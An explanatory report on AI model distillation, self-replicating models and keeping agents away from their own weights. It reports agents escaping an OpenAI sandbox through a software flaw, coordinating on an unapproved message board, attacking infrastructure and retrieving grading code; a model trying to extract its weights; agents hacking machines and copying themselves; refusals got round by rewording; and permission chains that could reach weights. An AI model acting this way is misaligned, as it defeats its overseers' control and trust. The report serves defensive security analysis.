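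The accused companies have said very little. DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax had not responded to the February accusations when TechInformed published its report. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* reports that none of the six answered requests for comment on the advisory, and that a Chinese embassy spokesman, Liu Chang, dismissed it as a deliberate attack on China's AI development. Alibaba had not replied to the Chinese newspaper Global Times in June either. Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, instead quote Tian Feng, formerly of the Chinese AI company SenseTime, who called distillation a widely used way to compress models and accused Anthropic of trying to "kick away the ladder".

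Anthropic competes with these companies and has long supported limits on chip exports to China, so it has an interest in the outcome. Its February post explains how it identified them but doesn't include the logs that would let outsiders check. But OpenAI has made similar accusations, and Google has reported attempts to extract abilities from Gemini. It seems very likely that large-scale distillation took place. It is less clear how much this contributed to the Chinese models.

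### How good the copies are

Early imitations were worse than they looked. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Arnav Gudibande, Eric Wallace and colleagues trained small open models on ChatGPT's answers. Raters judged about 70 per cent of the imitations' answers to be as good as ChatGPT's or better. But the imitations had mostly picked up ChatGPT's confident style, and they had hardly improved on tasks that the training examples didn't cover well.

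Distilling written reasoning works much better. DeepSeek's paper on R1 describes an experiment with two versions of an open Alibaba model that has 32 billion weights. DeepSeek trained one by reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for solving problems correctly, and the other on about 800,000 examples prepared with R1. The first solved 47 per cent of the problems in the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, and the second solved 72.6 per cent. R1 itself, a far larger model, solved 79.8 per cent.

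Even a small number of examples can help. In 2025 a group led by Niklas Muennighoff trained another version of the same Alibaba model on 1,000 carefully chosen problems, with reasoning written by Google's Gemini. Its score on the same competition rose from about 27 to 50 per cent. The model must have learned most of the mathematics earlier, since a thousand examples could hardly have taught it that much. Distillation seems to have trained it to apply that mathematics in long chains of reasoning.

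These experiments change the training method or data but keep the starting model the same or similar, so they give a fair idea of what distillation adds. A similar test for K3 would require training it again without the data from Claude and comparing the two versions. Only Moonshot AI could do that, and it has little reason to publish the result.

Outsiders have to rely on weaker evidence. Anthropic can see in its logs which questions a company asked, but not which answers the company used in training or how much they helped. Sometimes a model's output identifies it as Claude or ChatGPT, which suggests distillation but doesn't prove it, because the internet contains many chatbot answers and any company might collect some by accident. The timing of a new ability can also suggest distillation, but rivals often work on the same problems at once.

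The size of a campaign is also a poor guide to its effect. Muennighoff's experiment shows that a few well-chosen examples can matter far more than their number suggests. If each of DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges contained 1,000 tokens, they would total 150 million tokens, about 0.001 per cent of the 14.8 trillion in V3's main training. That small share could still have mattered, and DeepSeek may have collected other exchanges that Anthropic did not detect.

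K3 also contains much that Moonshot AI could not have learned from Claude's answers. Its layers were so unusual that vLLM's developers wrote new code for them, and text from another model doesn't show how to build such layers or train trillions of weights. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, argued in an April memo that models built by distillation have fragile foundations, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). That may be true for a company that only distills, but it is harder to believe of Moonshot AI, whose K3.1 Pro came within a point of Claude Opus 5.5 on a coding test.

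DeepSeek wrote in its report on V4 that the model was about three to six months behind the best models, as Lawfare notes. That gap alone doesn't show whether DeepSeek learned mainly from its rivals' last models or worked independently with fewer chips, because a company doing either would lag in this way.

### Is distillation duplication?

Some people regard distillation as theft. Just Security quotes Dmitri Alperovitch, a founder of the security company CrowdStrike, who attributes part of Chinese models' rapid progress to theft by this method. The case for calling distillation copying is strongest from the owner's point of view. A competitor gets abilities that were expensive to develop, at a small fraction of the cost, and can sell them to the owner's customers. If a thief who slightly changes every stolen weight still has a copy, it seems odd to excuse a company that gets much the same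 product through distillation.

But the student has its own weights, not the teacher's, and may have a different number of layers. Von Neumann's copier reproduces every symbol of a description, whereas distillation reproduces some of a model's behavior without copying any of the symbols. If the owner of a model reordered its experts, an exact copy would have the new order, but a student would be unaffected because the answers stay the same. The student also lacks any ability that the questions didn't bring out, while a stolen checkpoint contains all of the model's abilities, including ones the owner has never noticed.

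AI companies are in an awkward position when they object to others learning from their text. Fortune (2026) sets Anthropic's complaint beside the $1.5 billion it agreed to pay to settle a copyright suit brought by authors over books it used in training. The judge found that training on lawfully bought books was fair use, but that keeping a library of pirated copies was not. The ruling therefore treated learning from a text differently from copying the file. Anthropic could reply that a competitor's product is different from a published book, and that its rivals opened fraudulent accounts and broke terms they had accepted. The second objection is about how the rivals got the answers, so it would have less force against a company that bought them openly.

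On balance, distillation is better described as unauthorised learning than as duplication. The distinction matters in practice because California's SB 53 deals with the transfer of weights, and distillation transfers none. Osmonbekov (2026) reports that American export controls don't cover unauthorised distillation at scale either, and Anthropic has asked the government for help.

Distillation may also lose the teacher's safeguards. Anthropic argues that a student is unlikely to keep Claude's trained refusal to help with biological weapons, for example. This seems plausible, since a company that wants to copy a model's programming skill has no need to collect its refusals. A stolen checkpoint would still contain the safeguards at first, though the thief could train them away.

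### Why securing the weights doesn't help

A competitor could distil a company's models even if the company encrypted every checkpoint, ran its models only on protected hardware and vetted all its staff. Distillation requires access only to the answers that the company sends to paying customers, not to the weights.

Traffic limits don't help either. At a kilobyte per answer, the 28.8 million exchanges in Anthropic's letter about Alibaba come to about 29 gigabytes over 45 days. A service that sends out 1,000 gigabytes a day would send more than a thousand times as much in that period. Rinberg and colleagues' check would pass every answer, because the model wrote each one exactly as it should have. The competitor wants the visible text, so the answers contain no hidden message.

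The owner can only restrict who uses the model, how much they use it and what they see. The owner can require proof of identity, and Anthropic has tightened its checks on accounts for education, security research and start-ups, which distillers often exploited. But one network of resellers ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and replaced those that Anthropic closed. It also mixed distillation requests with those of ordinary customers.

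Rate limits, which cap how much an account can use, have a similar problem. The accounts in the Alibaba letter averaged about 26 exchanges a day. A programmer who uses Claude at work could easily send more, so a limit low enough to stop the campaign would also stop many of Anthropic's best customers.

AI companies can detect distillation by looking at many accounts together. A single request to analyse data carefully and explain the reasoning is normal, but tens of thousands of variations on it from hundreds of coordinated accounts are suspicious. The NSA, CISA and FBI recommend that AI companies share information with one another and with cloud providers, since a distiller may spread its requests among several of them. This probably catches crude campaigns, but it works less well if the distiller uses real people's questions. ClawBeat's *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale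 Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026), a summary of an article in The Hacker News, says that some companies passed their own customers' requests to Claude or bought transcripts from resellers. A company that buys transcripts doesn't need to send any requests itself.

Owners can also hide the model's reasoning, which is especially useful for training a copy. Anthropic normally shows customers a summary instead. According to Сизов, distillers found ways to make Claude reveal the reasoning anyway, and DeepSeek had earlier asked it to write out plausible reasoning for finished answers. *Stolen AI Reasoning Could Help China Build Cheaper Rivals* (Townsend, 2026) reported in October that researchers at the security firm Xint had used a flaw in one of OpenAI's processes to move reasoning traces between models, which could make distillation cheaper. Hiding the reasoning also makes it harder for honest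 customers to see where an answer went wrong.

The three agencies also make a more drastic suggestion, that companies subtly alter their answers when they suspect distillation. The Next Web objects that a wrongly suspected customer would get worse answers and have no way to know. This could affect many customers. Suppose one account in a thousand belongs to a distiller, and a detector catches 90 per cent of those accounts but also flags 1 per cent of honest ones. Among a million accounts, it would flag 900 distillers and 9,990 honest customers, so more than nine in ten of those who got altered answers would be honest.

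All these measures make distillation slower and more expensive, which may be very valuable to a company that releases a better model every few months. But they work by restricting use of the model, and that use is what the company sells. A company can fully prevent distillation only by keeping a model to itself, as the leading companies do with some of their strongest models before release.

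## Models that can copy their own weights

A company that does not release its strongest model to customers may still use it to write code and run commands on the company's own computers. Some of those computers may store the model's weights, so the company has to consider whether the model could copy the weights itself.

Von Neumann's automaton normally copies its own description, because the copier is one of its parts. A language model has no copier, and it normally can't read its own weights either. The processor uses the weights to compute every answer, but the model's input is only text, which doesn't contain them. A chatbot asked for a particular weight can therefore only make up a number. Zhang and colleagues likewise find no evidence that current models have complete access to themselves.

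An AI agent, which is a language model connected to software that carries out its commands, may have more access. When the model outputs a command, the software runs it under an account on a computer and returns the result as text. If that account can open the weight files and use the network, the agent can use the computer's file-copying program as its copier, and the weights go from one disk to another without passing through the model.

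### A network trained to output its weights

Training can give a small network some ability to output its own weights. *Neural Network Quine* (Chang and Lipson, 2018) describes one such network, named after quines, which are programs that print their own source code. A network can't output all its weights at once, because it has far more weights than outputs. For example, a layer that turns 100 numbers into 100 others has 10,000 weights. Chang and Lipson's network therefore outputs one weight at a time. It has 20,100 weights and an input position for each. Switching on a position makes the network output its estimate of the corresponding weight.

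Training is awkward because every adjustment that improves the estimates also changes the weights they have to match. The best of the standard training methods reduced the sum of squared errors from 90.16 to 32.10 and the typical error per weight from 0.067 to 0.040, which is still far from an exact copy. Chang and Lipson got their best result by alternating training with a step that overwrites the weights with the network's own estimates. They also trained a version to recognise handwritten digits, and found that it got worse at reproducing itself as it got better at this task.

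The method would be impractical for a large language model such as K3, which would need an input with 2.8 trillion positions. Even the small network relies on a fixed table of about two million random numbers, which it doesn't have to reproduce.

### Five ways to reproduce a language model

Hintze (2026), in *Self-Replicating Language Models*, compares five ways in which a language model could reproduce, and tests three of them.

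| Method | What the offspring inherits | Where variation comes from | Cost of one copy | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the weight file | The exact weights | Nowhere | A file copy | Works, but can't evolve |
| Train a new model from a "genome" | A string of code | Errors in reciting the string | Training a small model | Works, and selection improves it |
| Copy the weights with random changes | Slightly altered weights | The random changes | A file copy | Dies out, stops changing, or improves a little and stalls |
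| Teach a new model | The genome and some knowledge | Errors in reciting the string | Billions of tokens and days of processor time | Copies the genome almost exactly, but only part of the knowledge |
| Copy the weights and fine-tune | The weights and a collection of text | Changes to the text | One round of fine-tuning | Not tested |

The second method follows von Neumann most closely. The genome is a Python program of 1,791 bytes, which Claude Opus 5.5 wrote. Each generation has three steps:

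1. A program called the box runs the genome, which writes a training program.
2. The training program sets up a new model with about 1.2 million weights and trains it on the text of the genome.
3. The box prompts the new model with "Let there be life!" and records the string that it outputs. This string is the genome of the next generation.

The method therefore uses the genome twice, as a program and as training data. The genome is more like von Neumann's description than a checkpoint is, because it specifies how to build and train a model. At four bytes each, the weights take up about 2,600 times as much space as the genome.

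The copying is less reliable than von Neumann's, because the model has to memorise the genome and then choose each byte partly at random. Hintze followed one line of descent for three generations and took 20 offspring from each. Of these, 14, 15 and 14 were exact copies, and all the others had fatal errors. One would have saved its model under a misspelled name that the box didn't check for.

Hintze added 1,027 bytes of comments, which Python ignores, to test whether offspring inherit harmless errors. In one descendant, "ever" became "evs." in a comment. All 20 of its children had the same error, and so did all 20 offspring of one of those children. Von Neumann described this kind of inheritance for the by-product machine F.

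The third method shows how exact copying can replace inexact copying. Hintze let programs copy their own weights with small random changes, most of which were harmful. In 12 populations, a change to the program turned off the line that altered the weights. Programs with this change left more working offspring, and these populations ended up copying their weights exactly.

These models were tiny and contained almost no information apart from their own genomes. Hintze tested teaching with Qwen3-0.6B, a real language model with 0.6 billion weights, which is small by current standards. The parent generated text, and a new model trained on it using the parent's probabilities, as in distillation. After two billion tokens, which took about two days on an NVIDIA H200 chip, the new model beat guessing on standard tests by about a third as much as its parent did. Making a hundred better copies, each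 trained on ten billion tokens, would take about four and a half years on one gaming graphics card.

K3 has more than 4,000 times as many weights as this parent, so teaching takes far too many resources to be a practical way for a large model to reproduce. Teaching needs only the model's outputs, which is an advantage for an agent that can't reach its own weights. But for anyone who can reach the file, copying it is more accurate and takes far fewer resources.

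### Tests of agents copying weight files

*Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* (Pan, Dai and colleagues, December 2024) reported that two open models had launched working copies of themselves. A Llama model from Meta succeeded in 50 per cent of trials and a Qwen model from Alibaba in 90 per cent. The researchers had supplied the software for running commands, and the models already had access to the machine, so they didn't have to break into anything.

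RepliBench, a set of tests from 2025, divided self-replication into parts such as obtaining computing power and extracting weights. With ten attempts allowed per task, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored above 50 per cent in 15 of the 20 groups of tasks. But RepliBench never required a model to do all the parts in sequence.

In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026), Air, Volkov and colleagues tested the whole sequence. Each test used two simulated computers. One contained the agent and a set of weights it could read, and the other ran a website with an easily exploited security flaw. The agent's instructions were to break into the second computer and set up a working model there.

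The Qwen models ran on the same computer as the agent and copied their own weights. The Claude and GPT models ran on their developers' servers, where the agent couldn't reach the weights, so these models copied the weights of Qwen3.5-122B-A10B instead.

| Model | Runs without a refusal | Took control of the target | Copied the weights | Got the copy working |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 25 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
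| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 47 | 30 | 9 | 9 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 31 | 25 | 4 | 4 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 48 | 28 | 27 | 16 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 36 | 36 | 8 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 | 37 | 32 | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 36 | 35 | 35 | 29 |

GPT-5.4 got a copy working in 12 of 36 runs, whereas GPT-5 failed in all 47. The table excludes runs in which the model refused the task. Qwen3.5-122B-A10B refused 77 times out of 124, but the refusals were inconsistent, and rewording the instructions could avoid them.

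In a separate demonstration, Qwen3.6-27B copied itself from a computer in Canada to one in the United States, then to Finland and India. Each copy started the next attack, and the chain took 2 hours 41 minutes without human help.

The agents had a lot of help at the start. Air and colleagues gave them the target's address and left login details on its website. They made sure the target had processors able to run the model and installed no firewall or intrusion detection. But the researchers used general-purpose agent software and didn't train any model for the task, so a determined attacker might do better.

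Other tests show how copies might spread through a larger network. Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, built a worm, a program that spreads from one machine to another, around an open-weight model. They released it on an isolated network of 33 machines, all with common security weaknesses. In 15 seven-day runs, it installed itself on an average of 62 per cent of the machines. This figure overstates how often it copied the weights, because on machines without a suitable processor, the worm sent its prompts to infected machines that had one.

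*AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, October 2026) describes Anthropic's tests of whether models could spread across cheap household devices. *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices* (Nolan, 2026) reports that GLM-5.2, an open model from Z.AI, reached all eight machines in a simulated network in four of five trials. Smaller models could do many of the steps but not the whole sequence. Zhou and Freeman expect small models to match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at the same rate.

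Gregory Kurtzer, founder of the Rocky Linux operating system, objected that the researchers had told the programs to spread and left the target machines without passwords. His criticism counts against any claim that such a worm could already spread in ordinary homes. The test is better evidence that a model can install itself on a machine it can enter.

Zhou and Freeman's work also suggests that the scarcity of hardware will protect small models less and less. They ran a Gemma model with 26 billion weights on 15 television boxes costing about $55 each, though it ran slowly. K3's weights alone would fill the memory of 350 such boxes.

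All these agents were following instructions to copy a model. According to Air and colleagues, the British government's AI Security Institute recorded no spontaneous attempts in its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, even though the success rate in its simplified tests rose from 5 to 60 per cent between 2023 and 2025. Models have made such attempts in staged situations, though. Air and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers trained Claude 3 Opus on documents saying it would be retrained to comply with harmful requests. The model then tried to extract its weights in 35 to 80 per cent of trials, compared with 0.5 per cent without that training.

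### When the weights are not readable

In Air and colleagues' tests, the agent could read the weights from the start. A guarded laboratory model would be harder to steal because the agent would first have to get access to its weights, and perhaps to a decryption key. Opus 4.6 achieved its 81 per cent success rate without facing this main obstacle, so the rate is weak evidence of its chance of stealing a guarded model.

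Copying model weights is becoming easy for an agent that can read them. Once in control of the target, Opus 4 copied the weights in only 8 of 36 runs, but Opus 4.6 did so in all 35. Qwen3.6-27B succeeded in 27 of 28. A company would be unwise to let an agent read its weights and rely on it failing to copy them.

An agent that works inside an AI company may also have less to overcome than the agents in these tests, because it may already have a valid account and might not have to break into anything. Large file transfers are routine at such a company, and Air and colleagues point out that this makes theft harder to notice. Their agents needed 30 to 60 minutes for each copy, while the paper cites a median of ten days for companies to detect an intruder. A cap on outgoing traffic would help, particularly since K3's checkpoint is about 12 times as large as the 119 gigabytes of weights that the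 Claude models copied.

### The OpenAI incident of July 2026

In July 2026, agents at OpenAI reached computers the company had meant to keep them away from. OpenAI was testing how well GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable internal research model could attack computer systems. It had turned off some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities, and was running the agents in a sandbox, an environment isolated from the internet and from its internal systems.

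OpenAI writes in its technical report that the agents got around the isolation and attacked both OpenAI's research infrastructure and Hugging Face's systems. They got out through Artifactory, a shared store of software packages, by exploiting a previously unknown flaw. Agents had already used Artifactory in May to send one another messages.

Two staff members of METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated the attack with an outside contractor. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents communicated on an unapproved message board and about 700 joined the attack. They seem to have attacked mainly to find out how OpenAI was scoring the test.

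The investigation covered events up to 13 July. Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter *AI #195* quotes OpenAI's account of a later episode, on 19 July, in which five agents used other agents' work to run commands on OpenAI's research computers, change evaluation settings and retrieve private grading code.

This is evidence about access rather than theft of weights, since grading code isn't a checkpoint and an agent that wants a better score has little use for a copy of its weights. But the agents ran commands on computers they weren't supposed to reach and retrieved files they weren't supposed to see. Whether agents in that position could also copy weights would depend on which files the accounts on those computers could open and what data could leave the network.

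### Separating an agent from its weights

The tests and the OpenAI incident suggest that when a company uses its own model as an agent, the account the model acts under should have no path to the storage or server memory that holds its weights. None of these sources states the rule in this form, but it follows from how an agent works. The model has no copier of its own, so it can copy its weights only if some account lets it reach them. The rule applies least privilege to the model itself, and it works whatever the model's motives are.

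To follow it, the company would run the model on one machine and the agent's commands on another, with only text passing between them. Only the first machine needs the weights. The Claude and GPT models in Air and colleagues' tests were set up this way, which is why they copied Qwen's weights instead of their own. But the tests don't show how well the separation would hold, because nobody asked the models to attack their developers' servers.

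Hintze used a similar rule in the experiments. Each model ran in the box without access to the network or the other models' folders, so that it couldn't just copy its parent's weight file.

An agent whose account can't open the weight files directly can still reach them through a combination of permissions that each look harmless. Suppose the agent can add packages to a shared store, and a second computer installs packages from that store using an account that can modify the inference engine. The agent could then get its own code into the engine, which reads every weight. A company can look for such chains by listing what each account can read, change or run, then following the connections from the agent's account. It would still miss unknown flaws like the one in Artifactory, so it should keep shared services to a minimum and put further barriers behind them. OpenAI similarly concluded that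 security controls must be independent of one another.

The rule is hardest to follow when the agent's job is to improve AI models. *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (2026) describes experiments in which a model repairs a damaged copy of itself and edits its own weights, which requires access to them. An agent doing more ordinary research may also need checkpoints, for example to fine-tune a model or compare two versions.

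A company could often deal with this by giving the agent the same kind of narrow interface that its model testers use, which accepts questions and returns scores. This works well for standard tests, but less well if the agent has to write new training code, because that code will have access to the weights when it runs. The company could run such code on machines with no outside connection and strictly limit what output leaves them. It could also have agents test ideas on small models whose weights would matter little if they leaked.

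The rule should cover the company's other models too. If two agents running on different models can read each other's weights, each could copy the other's. A thief who took over either agent's account would also accept any valuable model, not just the one that agent runs on.

The company can also leave a decoy, a worthless file that looks like a checkpoint, where agents can find it, and set an alarm for when any account opens it. Access to real weights may look like routine work in the logs, but no legitimate task needs the decoy, so a single attempt to read it would be a reason to stop the agent and investigate.
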